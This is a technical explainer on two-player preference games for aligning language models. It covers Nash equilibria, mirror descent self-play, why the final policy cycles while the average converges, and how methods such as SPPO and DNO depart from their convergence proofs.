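# Last-iterate convergence and regularization in two-player preference games

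## The preference game, its equilibrium, and what it means to converge

A training procedure has last-iterate convergence when its final model approaches the solution the procedure aims at. With many procedures, only the average of all the models produced during training approaches the solution, and the final model may stay far from it. The difference matters for a family of methods that adjust language models to human preferences by treating training as a two-player game, where the solution is an equilibrium.

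A language model's responses are partly random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. For a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π, where π(y) is the probability of response y. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it using human judgements, which are mostly comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than scoring either response.

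### From comparisons to a game

For a single prompt, the preference matrix P is a table whose entry P(y≻y') is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y'. The entries for (y, y') and (y', y) sum to 1, and a response compared with itself gets 1/2. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed training language models directly against this table. Real text has far too many possible responses to write the table out, so the paper fits a second neural network, a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the entry. Each prompt has its own table. The theory treats one prompt at a time, and the paper shows that its result carries over when prompts vary.

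*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most analyses take the preference game as fixed and known, and study only how fast a procedure reaches its equilibrium. A proof of convergence then applies to the game defined by the preference model. If that model misrepresents what people prefer, the procedure converges to the equilibrium of the wrong game.

Given P, any response has a win rate against any policy. If the opponent draws its response from π, response y wins with probability

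w(y) = Σ P(y≻y') π(y'), summed over all y'.

A policy's win rate against π is the average of w(y) over the responses the policy produces. In the preference game, two players each choose a policy, each policy produces a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. The two win rates always sum to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and the rules are the same for both players, so it is symmetric.

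A cautious player would look for the policy with the best worst case, that is, the policy whose lowest win rate over all possible opponents is as high as possible. Call that guaranteed win rate v. A short argument shows that v is exactly one half:

1. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the win rate that the first player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate to which the second player can hold the first. Both are v.
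2. The second player's win rate is 1 minus the first player's. Holding the first player to v is therefore the same as guaranteeing 1 − v for oneself.
3. The game is symmetric, so the second player can guarantee exactly what the first can. Hence v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

So some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) called such a policy a "von Neumann winner" and stressed that it exists for any preferences, as long as the policy may randomize. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) call the same policy a minimax winner in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

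### Two games with three responses

The smallest interesting case has three responses, where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with certainty. Each entry below is the probability that people prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **3** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every response has a win rate of (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/2 against the policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so no opponent can have a win rate above 1/2 and this policy is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because the three responses' win rates against any policy sum to 1.5. At an equilibrium none of them exceeds 1/2, so all three must equal 1/2, and solving those three equations gives each response a probability of 1/3.

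Preferences can form a cycle even when no response wins with certainty. The classic example is the Condorcet paradox, in which one third of people rank the responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the last third rank them 3, 1, 2. Each person is consistent, yet 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each by a two-thirds majority. If all three majorities shrink equally, the equilibrium stays the same. If they become unequal, the equilibrium shifts, and each response gets probability in proportion to the winning margin between the other two.

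Munos and colleagues work through a case of this kind. Three groups of people each hold one firm opinion (the first always prefers 2 to 1, the second 1 to 3, the third 3 to 2) and split evenly on everything else. When the groups are the same size, the equilibrium again gives each option probability one third. If the first group shrinks slightly, to 30.3% of the population, and the others grow to 34.8% each, the equilibrium also moves only slightly, to about (0.348, 0.348, 0.303).

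Now change a single pair in the table, so that 1 beats 3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Response 1 beats every other response, so the only equilibrium is to produce it every time, (1, 0, 0). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no two responses tie, there are two cases. If one response beats all the others, the only equilibrium is to produce it every time. If no response does, every equilibrium mixes several responses.

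A preference cycle does not always make the equilibrium mixed. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, but the fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium is to always play the fourth.

The equilibrium may not be unique when there are ties. If people are indifferent between all responses, every entry is 1/2, every policy wins exactly half the time against every other, and every policy is an equilibrium. Less extreme ties are plausible because language is full of near-copies. If people like two phrasings of the best answer equally well and prefer both to everything else, any split of the probability between the two is an equilibrium. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, state that the equilibrium strategies of a two-player constant-sum game are unique. This is too strong in general,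 though their own definitions of convergence allow for a set of equilibria.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the more common method, does not involve a game. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score r(y), usually under the Bradley-Terry assumption that P(y≻y') = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))). They then train the language model to raise its expected score. Scores place all responses in one order, so they cannot reproduce a cycle. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when the table has no cycle. In the case of the three groups, a reward model gives response 1 a slightly higher score than the rest, so a policy that simply maximizes the score produces response 1 every time. How often cycles occur in practice is less clear. Liu and colleagues show that if labelers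 draw their rankings at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. With only three responses, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. These results come from models of how people rank things, not from measurements of what people think of chatbot answers.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

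Defining convergence requires a measure that shrinks as a policy gets closer to equilibrium. The literature uses two such measures, which can give conflicting results.

The first depends on the best response, meaning the policy that wins most often against a given π. Since a policy's win rate is an average over its responses, always producing the response with the highest w(y) is a best response, so finding one means looking for the largest entry in a list. The duality gap, as Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, define it for this game, is the highest win rate that any opponent reaches against π, minus the lowest win rate to which any opponent can hold π. In a symmetric game those two numbers sum to 1, and the definition collapses to

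Gap(π) = 2 × (highest w(y) against π) − 1.

The gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. On the cycle, the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) produces response 1 too often. Against this policy, response 1 wins 50% of the time, response 2 wins 37.5%, and response 3, which beats response 1, wins 0.5 + 0 + 0.125 = 62.5%. The policy therefore wins 37.5% of the time against response 3, and the gap is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. A policy that always produces response 1 loses to response 3 every time, so its gap is 1, the maximum. In the second game, where response 1 beats everything, the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a gap of 0.5, because response 1 wins 75% of the time against it.

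The second measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which compares two probability distributions directly and does not involve P:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)), summed over all y.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and infinite when π gives any probability to a response that μ never produces. It is not symmetric, although the two directions are close for nearby distributions. For example, the divergence from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to the uniform policy is 0.059 nats, and in the other direction it is 0.057.

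The duality gap and the KL divergence from equilibrium can disagree. Suppose that response 1 beats each of the others by only 51 to 49, and that a policy always produces response 2. An opponent can gain very little against this policy, so its duality gap is 0.02, but the KL divergence from the equilibrium policy (1, 0, 0) to it is infinite. Rates in the two measures therefore cannot be compared directly. Munos and colleagues bound a KL divergence, while *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) gives its result in duality gaps.

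### The mirror descent step

Almost every method in this field modifies one basic update, mirror descent. At step t, compute the win rate w_t(y) of every response against the current policy π_t. Then choose the next policy by trading off two things, a high win rate against π_t and a small KL divergence from it:

π_{t+1} = the π that maximizes η Σ π(y) w_t(y) − KL(π‖π_t).

The step size η sets how much the win rate counts in this trade, and so how far one update moves the policy. The maximization has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, gives η w_t(y) − log(π(y)/π_t(y)) = constant, and therefore

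π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η w_t(y)).

The update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of η times its win rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. This form of the update is called multiplicative weights or Hedge. Starting from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) on the cycle, with η = 1, one step gives about (0.498, 0.220, 0.282). Response 3 had the highest win rate, so it gains probability, mostly from response 2.

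Starting from a uniform policy, the formula makes π_t(y) proportional to the exponential of η times the sum of all past win rates of y, so the policy depends on its whole history. The formula also needs a separate adjustable number for each response, the logarithm of that response's probability, to which each step adds η w_t(y). The proofs assume a tabular policy, meaning one that has such a number for every response. A neural network lacks these separate numbers, since changing its parameters to favour one response changes the probabilities of many others.

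The preference game has two players, each updating against the other. Swamy and colleagues proved that if both start from the same policy, their win rates are the same at every step and the two policies remain identical. Training can therefore keep a single model in memory and have it play against itself, hence the name self-play.

Papers in this field use different symbols for the same ideas. The symbols here are those of Munos and colleagues. Besides η, the later methods need the reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training, and the regularization strength τ, the weight of a penalty on the KL divergence from μ.

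| | Scale of preferences | Reference policy | Regularization strength | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | 0 to 1 | μ | τ | η_t |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0 to 1 | π_ref | β | η |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 to 1 | π_ref, "magnet" | α | η |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 to 1 | π_ref | τ | none |
| Swamy and colleagues | −1 to 1 | none | none | η |

Swamy and colleagues, like Dudík and colleagues before them, record a preference as 2P − 1, so a tie is 0 and a certain win is 1. Gaps on that scale are twice as large as they are here, so a step size of η there is equivalent to 2η here. Munos and colleagues also use β, but for a mixing weight in their neural-network algorithm.

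### Average and last iterates

Suppose a training run produces the policies π_1, …, π_T. The last iterate is π_T. The average iterate is the mixture (π_1 + … + π_T)/T, which gives each response the mean of its T probabilities. A run converges in the average iterate if the gap of the mixture tends to zero as T grows, and in the last iterate if the gap of π_T does. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, add a weaker notion, best-iterate convergence, which requires only that the smallest gap so far tend to zero. They also note that if the gap of the last iterate vanishes, the policies approach the *set* of equilibria but may not converge to any one equilibrium. In the game of ties, for example, the policies could keep changing forever while the gap stays exactly zero.

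Plain self-play with mirror descent converges in the average iterate, and the proof is short enough to give nearly whole. It rests on regret, the amount by which the best single response, chosen in hindsight, would have outscored the policies that the run played:

Reg(T) = max over y of Σ w_t(y) − Σ (win rate of π_t against π_t), both sums over t = 1, …, T.

In self-play the policy faces itself, so every term of the second sum is 1/2. The first sum is T times the win rate of y against the average policy, because a win rate is linear in the opponent's probabilities. Putting the two together, Reg(T)/T is the highest win rate against the average policy minus 1/2, and so

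Gap(average policy) = 2 Reg(T)/T.

Any procedure whose regret grows more slowly than T, called a no-regret procedure, therefore has an average that converges. Swamy and colleagues prove their theorem for preference games this way. The idea is much older, and it also holds when the two players run different algorithms. *Optimistic Online Learning in Symmetric Cone Games* (2025) states the general bound, which is the sum of the two players' regrets divided by T, and cites a 1999 proof by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

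What remains is to bound the regret of mirror descent. Suppose there are n responses and the run starts from the uniform policy. Let Z_t be the total by which step t rescales. Unrolling the update gives π_{T+1}(y) = (1/n) exp(η Σ w_t(y)) / (Z_1 × … × Z_T), and since no probability exceeds 1,

η Σ w_t(y) ≤ log n + Σ log Z_t.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 under π_t, so Hoeffding's lemma gives log Z_t ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Subtracting T/2 from the summed win rates then gives Reg(T) ≤ (log n)/η + ηT/8. Increasing the step size η shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 log n / T), which makes the gap of the average policy at most √(2 log n / T).

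For the three-response cycle, this guarantees a gap below 0.15 after 100 steps and below 0.015 after 10,000. The rate is of order 1/√T, so a hundred times as many steps reduces the bound tenfold. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives a faster rate, of order 1/T, for the average when both players use an optimistic variant of the update, and Nguyen and colleagues note that no uniform average can beat 1/T in the worst case. The bound depends on the number of responses n only through log n, but there are so many possible texts that even log n can be large. If the initial policy π_1 is not uniform, log(1/π_1(y)) replaces log n, so the bound is weak when the best reply y to the average policy is something the initial model almost never writes.

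None of this constrains the last policy, because the argument only involves sums over t, and the average policy can be at equilibrium even when every individual policy is far from it. Suppose a run on the cycle always produces response 1 at the first step, response 2 at the second, response 3 at the third, and then repeats. After every third step the average is exactly (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has a gap of zero. But each individual policy always loses to one of the other responses, so whenever the run stops, the last policy has a gap of 1, the largest possible.

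Mirror descent takes small steps and does not jump around like that. In the second game, response 1 has the highest win rate against every policy that gives all three responses positive probability, so each step raises its probability, and both the last policy and the average approach (1, 0, 0). In the cyclic game, no response keeps the highest win rate for long, and the policies circle the equilibrium without converging to it.

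## Why plain self-play circles the equilibrium

The circling is easiest to derive when the step size η is vanishingly small, because training then becomes a continuous flow. Taking logarithms of the mirror descent update gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = log π_t(y) + η w_t(y) − log Z_t,

where Z_t is the total that rescales the probabilities. Now let η shrink, and measure time as η multiplied by the number of steps. The update becomes

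d/dt log π(y) = w(y) − 1/2.

The 1/2 is the policy's win rate against itself, and it replaces the rescaling. Biologists call this the replicator equation. In it, a type spreads when it does better than the population average and shrinks when it does worse.

### Infinitely small steps: a closed orbit

Let π* be an equilibrium. The KL divergence from π* to the current policy changes at the rate

d/dt KL(π*‖π) = −Σ π*(y) (w(y) − 1/2) = 1/2 − (win rate of π* against π).

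Suppose that π* gives every response some probability, as the equilibrium of the three-response cycle does. No response wins more than half the time against π*, and the average of these win rates, weighted by π*, is one half. So every response wins exactly half the time against π*. Any other policy is a mixture of responses, so π* also wins exactly half the time against it. The right-hand side is therefore zero, and the KL divergence stays at its starting value. Since the divergence would have to fall to zero for the policy to converge to π*, the policy cannot converge to π* unless it starts there.

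The flow conserves the KL divergence from the uniform policy, which on the cycle depends only on the product π(1)π(2)π(3), so this product stays fixed. A policy that starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has a product of 1/32, compared with 1/27 at the equilibrium, and it travels around the loop of policies whose product is 1/32. Response 1 is common at first, so response 3, which beats it, gains. Once response 3 is common, response 2 gains, and then response 1 again. Close to the equilibrium, one lap takes about 22 units of time, or about 220 steps at η = 0.1.

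The same equation explains why the average policy converges. Integrating it from 0 to T gives log(π_T(y)/π_0(y)) as T times the amount by which response y beats the average policy. The gap of the average policy is therefore (2/T) × max_y log(π_T(y)/π_0(y)). On a closed loop the logarithm stays bounded, so this gap shrinks like 1/T while the current policy keeps cycling.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves this recurrence for two-player zero-sum games in general. The result covers Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of procedures in which each player picks the policy with the highest accumulated payoff minus a penalty. Multiplicative weights in continuous time is the case where the penalty is negative entropy, and a squared-length penalty gives recurrence too. Despite the name, the regularization has less influence as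 training goes on, because the penalty keeps a fixed size while the accumulated payoffs grow.

Besides the conserved quantity, their proof uses the fact that the flow preserves volume when the coordinates are the logarithms of the probability ratios. A cloud of starting points can therefore change shape but cannot contract onto the equilibrium. Because the flow also stays within bounds, a theorem of Henri Poincaré from 1890 implies that it brings almost every starting point back arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

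Because the theorem covers only "almost every" starting pair, it doesn't guarantee recurrence in self-play, where both players start from the same policy. Such pairs have zero volume among all possible pairs, so they could all be exceptions. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, addressed this case by studying one policy that plays against itself. They found the same recurrence whenever some equilibrium uses every response, and with three responses they proved that every orbit is exactly periodic. With more responses, the policy keeps returning near its start but need not retrace its path. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the recurrence argument to games with several moves and hidden information.

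### Real steps: an outward spiral

Actual training takes steps of finite size, and these make matters worse. Substituting the update into the definition of the KL divergence gives the exact change over one step, again for an equilibrium that uses every response:

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) − KL(π*‖π_t) = log Z_t − η/2 = log Σ π_t(y) exp(η(w_t(y) − 1/2)).

The sum is an average of exponentials under π_t. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at least the exponential of the average exponent. The average exponent is zero because the policy wins half the time against itself. The sum is therefore at least 1, and its logarithm is at least 0. Equality holds only when all the win rates are the same, which happens only when π_t is already an equilibrium. Every step from any other policy increases the KL divergence. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved this result for two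 players in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, and extended it to networks of more players and to other regularizers.

In the step on the cycle from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to about (0.498, 0.220, 0.282), with η = 1, the KL divergence from the equilibrium rises from 0.0566 to 0.0605. Before rescaling, the three multiplied probabilities are 0.824, 0.364 and 0.467, which sum to 1.655. The increase in divergence is log 1.655 − 0.5 ≈ 0.0039, which matches the formula.

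Continuing the same run for 24 steps takes the policy almost exactly once round.

| Step | Policy | KL from equilibrium | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.250, 0.250) | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| 6 | (0.305, 0.182, 0.513) | 0.087 | 0.21 |
| 12 | (0.134, 0.449, 0.417) | 0.130 | 0.28 |
| 18 | (0.302, 0.576, 0.122) | 0.185 | 0.45 |
| 24 | (0.685, 0.170, 0.145) | 0.261 | 0.52 |

At the end of the cycle, Response 1 is again the most likely, but with 68% of the probability instead of 50%. The duality gap doubles over the full cycle. It fluctuates along the way and is lower at step 6 than at the start, so a developer who watched it for only a few steps could think the run was converging. The average of the 24 policies before the last has a gap of about 0.04.

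The spiral goes outward for a geometric reason. In log-probability coordinates, the orbits of the continuous flow are the boundaries of convex regions around the equilibrium, and each update moves in a straight line tangent to the current orbit. A tangent to a convex region never enters its interior, so the step lands on a larger orbit. The extragradient method counters this by taking its direction from a look-ahead point. Following the orbit more accurately would not make play converge. Boone and Piliouras mention integration schemes from physics that avoid the outward drift, but these recover only the recurrence of the continuous flow.

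For small η, the KL rises at each step by about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates under the current policy. Halving η cuts the rise per step to a quarter but doubles the number of steps in a lap, so the rise per lap halves. A smaller η therefore slows the drift but never stops or reverses it. Near the equilibrium of the cycle, one lap raises the KL by about 20% at η = 0.1 and about 2% at η = 0.01.

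The KL divergence grows without limit, so the policy spirals toward the boundary, where at least one response has zero probability. If the divergence stayed below some bound, the policy would remain in a region that excludes the equilibrium and where every response keeps a minimum probability. Within that region, the divergence would rise by at least some fixed positive amount per step, so it would exceed the bound after finitely many steps. Cheung proved this result in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* for any constant step size up to 1/4, and for networks of players as well as pairs.

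On the three-response cycle, a policy on the boundary never produces at least one of the responses. Its gap is at least 1/3, and the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) attains that minimum. A long enough run of plain self-play therefore ends with a policy that some opponent beats at least about two times in three, and possibly much more often. At step 24 in the table, the policy is still short of the boundary, but the best opponent already wins 76% of the time. The regret bound still caps the average policy's gap at η/4 plus a term that vanishes with time, so at η = 0.1 the cap is 0.025 in the long run.

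The policy does not settle at the boundary. For two-player games with a unique equilibrium that uses every response, and for small enough steps, Cheung showed that at least two response probabilities fall below any given threshold and later recover to a fixed level, infinitely often. On the cycle, his condition requires a step size below about 0.024, and the probabilities recover to a level that is also about 0.024. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, play does not stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium, although the condition in one of its two main theorems excludes rock-paper-scissors.

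Decreasing the step size during the run does not bring the policy closer to equilibrium. Jensen's inequality holds for every η, so the KL divergence cannot fall under any schedule, and Bailey and Piliouras explicitly allow for decreasing steps. A fast enough decrease keeps the policy off the boundary. By Hoeffding's lemma, a step raises the KL divergence by at most η²/8, so a schedule of η = 1/t adds at most 0.21 nats in total. The policy then keeps circling, ever more slowly, at least as far from equilibrium as it started.

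Sampling noise in training does not push the policy towards the centre either. Language-model training uses comparisons with sampled responses, not exact win rates. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021) studies players who each draw a strategy at random every round and update on how all their strategies would have done against the opponent's draw. It shows that the players' strategies still diverge from the set of equilibria. This again follows from Jensen's inequality. For one sampled opponent y', the rescaling total is at least exp(η × the policy's win rate against y'). Averaged over opponents drawn from the policy itself, that win rate is 1/2, so the expected KL divergence rises just as before. On the cycle, it rises even when the policy starts at the equilibrium, where an update with exact win rates would leave the policy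 unchanged.

### When the final policy does converge

Everything so far assumes an equilibrium that uses every response. At the other extreme, one response beats all the others. Call it response 1, and let m be its smallest winning margin, so that it wins with probability at least 1/2 + m against each rival. Its win rate against the current policy is then at least 1/2 + m(1 − π(1)), because it ties with itself and gains at least m against everything else. Putting this into the replicator equation gives a clean result for the odds π(1)/(1 − π(1)):

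d/dt log(π(1)/(1 − π(1))) ≥ m.

The odds of the best response grow at least as fast as exp(mt). Its probability rises at every moment and tends to 1, and the last policy converges along with the average.

With finite steps, the update raises a response's probability only if exp(η w(y)) exceeds the average of that quantity under the policy, so a response that narrowly beats every other can still lose probability. Suppose response 1 beats responses 2 and 3 just 51% of the time, response 2 always beats response 3, and the current policy is (0.02, 0.49, 0.49). Response 1 wins 51% of the time against this policy, but response 2 wins 74%. At η = 1, response 1 falls from 0.0200 to 0.0196. The loss is temporary, because response 3 soon becomes rare and response 1 beats response 2, but response 1 takes roughly 400 steps to become as probable as response 2.

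A small step size prevents such setbacks. Bounding the variance of the win rates shows that if the step size η is at most 1 and below 5m, the probability of response 1 rises at every step, despite the cycle among the losing responses. In the four-response example of Liu and colleagues, where the best response's narrowest win is 51 to 49, this means η below 0.05.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of beating any given opponent increases with the score r(y), so the response with the highest score has the highest win rate against every policy, not just a win rate above one half. Its probability therefore rises at every step for any η. The ratio of any other response's probability to the top response's shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, so convergence is linear. A developer who believes that a single score captures people's preferences and that one response has the top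 score need not abandon plain self-play because of circling.

Some equilibria fall between these two extremes, mixing some responses and never using the rest. Among these, consider an equilibrium that uses as many responses as any equilibrium does. Every unused response loses to it, so as long as the current policy still produces such responses, the equilibrium beats the policy and the KL divergence falls. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that the unused responses die out and the policy then wanders among the ones that remain. Boone and Piliouras give an example which, on the 0-to-1 scale of preferences, amounts to three responses that beat one another 55 to 45 in a cycle, plus a fourth that always loses to all three. From the uniform policy, the continuous flow goes straight to the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). From (3/16, 5/16, 1/4, 1/4), it eliminates the fourth response and ends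 up circling among the other three. Early in such a run, training would look like healthy progress because the model really is losing its worst answers.

Circling comes from equilibria that balance responses which beat one another in a cycle. Without ties, every mixed equilibrium is of this kind. With ties, a mixed equilibrium need not cause circling. If two phrasings are equally good against every opponent, mirror descent never changes the ratio between them. If both also beat everything else, the last policy converges to a mixture that keeps their initial proportions.

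### Has anyone seen a language model do this?

No published work appears to have measured a language model circling the equilibrium of a preference game. Wang and colleagues state that the last policy cycles under mirror descent and that a single model therefore cannot fully match people's preferences. But their evidence for the cycling consists of game-theoretic results, a small illustration, and a test of deep reinforcement learning on Kuhn poker, a simplified card game.

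The absence of reports of circling is only weak evidence against it, because circling would be easy to miss. Every exact mirror descent step produces a policy that beats its predecessor. The step maximizes η times the win rate against the current policy, minus a KL penalty for moving away from it. Keeping the current policy would score η/2 with no penalty, so a new policy must win more than half the time to score higher. A team that compares each checkpoint only with the one before would therefore see steady improvement throughout the cycle. In the run in the table, the policy at step 6 beats the starting policy 54% of the time, the policy at step 12 roughly ties with it at 49.6%, and the policy at step 18 wins only 44%. Playing late checkpoints against much earlier ones would reveal the pattern.

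Short runs could also hide the cycling. Near the equilibrium of a three-response cycle, a lap takes about 11/(ηm) steps, where m is now the probability that each response beats the next, minus one half. At η = 1, that is about 22 steps when every win is certain but over 200 when the majorities are 55 to 45. In the second case, a run of a few dozen updates would cover only a small part of a lap, which is hard to distinguish from a path that converges.

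## What an average over past models means for language models

A self-play run whose policies cycle can still produce a good policy, because the regret bound applies to the average of those policies. Several well-known methods for language models have only this guarantee, but their experiments use a single model from the run rather than the average.

### Proofs about the average, experiments on one model

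Swamy and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) rewards each response with its win rate against the current policy and uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to increase that reward. For a single choice among responses, the idealized version is exactly the mirror descent step. For tasks with H successive choices among |A| options, such as controlling a robot's movements, it applies the step to each choice separately. After T steps, the gap of the average policy is at most of order H√(log|A| / T).

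These rates are slow for language models. Suppose responses have 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the step acts on whole responses and starts from a uniform policy, the bound √(2 log n / T) falls to 0.1 only after more than 400,000 steps. Starting from a trained model reduces this to 40,000 steps if the model gives the best reply to the average policy a probability of e^−200, or about one nat per token.

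The idealized SPO algorithm returns the mixture of all T policies, but the practical one returns the single policy that does best on validation data. Swamy and colleagues tested it on control problems, not on language models, and the difference matters in one of their experiments. A simulated robot walks on a plane, and the preferences over where it stops are cyclic. Each stopping point loses to points in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and within a slice the points farther from the center win. During training, the robot's stopping points move around in full circles. Swamy and colleagues count this as a success because the average over training covers every direction, as the equilibrium should. But if each policy heads mostly one way, as the circling suggests, any single policy loses to one that heads for the next slice.

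They also prove a faster rate, of order 1/T, for the case where one policy clearly beats all the others. Averaging slows convergence in that case, because the first policy keeps a 1/T share of the mixture and the mixture's gap therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/T. The last policy of plain self-play approaches the winner exponentially fast.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same step to language models under the name SPPO. An exact step changes the logarithm of a response's probability by η w_t(y) − log Z_t. SPPO samples five responses to each prompt, estimates their win rates by using a small preference model to compare them with one another, and trains the network by least squares to make those changes. The paper proves that the gap of the mixture is of order 1/√T if the network can fit the changes exactly and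 η shrinks like 1/√T.

The experiments depart from these conditions in three ways:

- **The run has three iterations.** At T = 3 the regret bound is below 1, the largest possible gap, only if the starting model already gives the best reply a probability above 22%. For responses of any length, the theorem then guarantees nothing.
- **The step size is 1,000.** A response that wins 60% of the time should then gain 100 nats, which would multiply its probability by about 10^43. No network gets near that target in one pass over the data at a small learning rate, so the length of training determines the real step.
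- **A constant, η/2, replaces log Z_t.** The true value is larger unless every response has the same win rate, so the target probabilities sum to more than 1 and no policy can match them.

Exact updates with η = 1,000 would behave badly on the three-response cycle. Starting from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the policy would almost always produce response 3 after step 1, response 2 after steps 2 and 3, and response 1 after steps 4 to 6, with a gap near 1 each time. The short training passes probably prevent this in SPPO.

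Wu and colleagues evaluate the three models separately and do not test their mixture. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rises from 17.1% for the starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% for the three models. According to the preference model, each model also beats the one before it, but exact mirror descent steps produce the same pattern even when the iterates circle without converging.

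The third method, Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), avoids log Z_t. In an exact step, the changes in log-probability of two responses differ by η times the difference in their win rates, because log Z_t cancels. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, train the network to match these differences. For a single step, their theorem bounds the squared distance between the learned policy and the exact update by a term proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of training pairs. For convergence over many steps, they rely on the result for SPO and expect the errors of the individual steps to add to its bound. The algorithm they analyze returns the uniform mixture.

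Practical DNO is close to repeated direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse response without a separate reward model. DNO uses GPT-4 as the judge, adds GPT-4's own answers to the candidates, and keeps only pairs with a wide margin. It also labels the better response as certain to win. The exact step would give this label only if the difference in win rates were infinite, which Rosset and colleagues acknowledge and compensate for by rescaling. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 7% to 33%. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) is an empirical study of the method.

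Like practical SPO, practical DNO returns the policy that does best on validation data, so the result depends on how validation ranks the policies. If validation measures the win rate against a fixed opponent, it favors a good reply to that opponent, which can be far from an equilibrium. Suppose the opponent plays (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) in the 24-step run on the cycle. Among the policies at steps 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24, the last has the highest win rate, 57%, because it produces a lot of response 1 and the opponent produces a lot of response 2. It also has the largest gap, 0.52. The policy at step 6 has the smallest gap, 0.21, but wins only 47% of the time.

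Guarantees for the average are still appearing. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) modifies SPPO because SPPO's preference model often strongly favors one of two responses that mean nearly the same thing. S-SPPO pulls such win rates toward one half, in proportion to how similar the responses are. If the correction applies to each pair separately, the pair's two win rates still sum to 1, so the corrected table also defines a preference game. The averaged policy's gap in that game is of order 1/√T, under the same assumption that the network can fit the updates.

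The corrected game can have a different equilibrium. If responses 1 and 2 of the cycle are similar enough to halve the margin between them, the equilibrium moves from one third each to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has a gap of 0.2 in the original game. That is an improvement only if the original margin was wrong. The experiments again report results for three separate models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that plain SPPO applied to Llama-3-8B fell from 31.0 to 30.1 to 29.8 over its three iterations, while S-SPPO rose from 30.0 to 31.5. They attribute the decline to overconfident preferences. Three scores are too few to rule out other causes, but they show that the last model in a run is not always the best.

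### What it costs to play the average

Rosset and colleagues call it "unrealistic" to deploy the uniform mixture. If we draw a number t uniformly at random from 1 to T and let π_t write the response, we sample exactly from the average policy while running only one model. The objection is therefore wrong if it means that a mixture of T models needs T times the computation for each response.

A single drawn model must generate the whole response. Drawing a new model at every token could join one model's opening to another's conclusion. Simply averaging the models' next-token probabilities causes the same problem. A correct token-by-token average weights each model by the probability it gave to the text so far, which requires running all T models.

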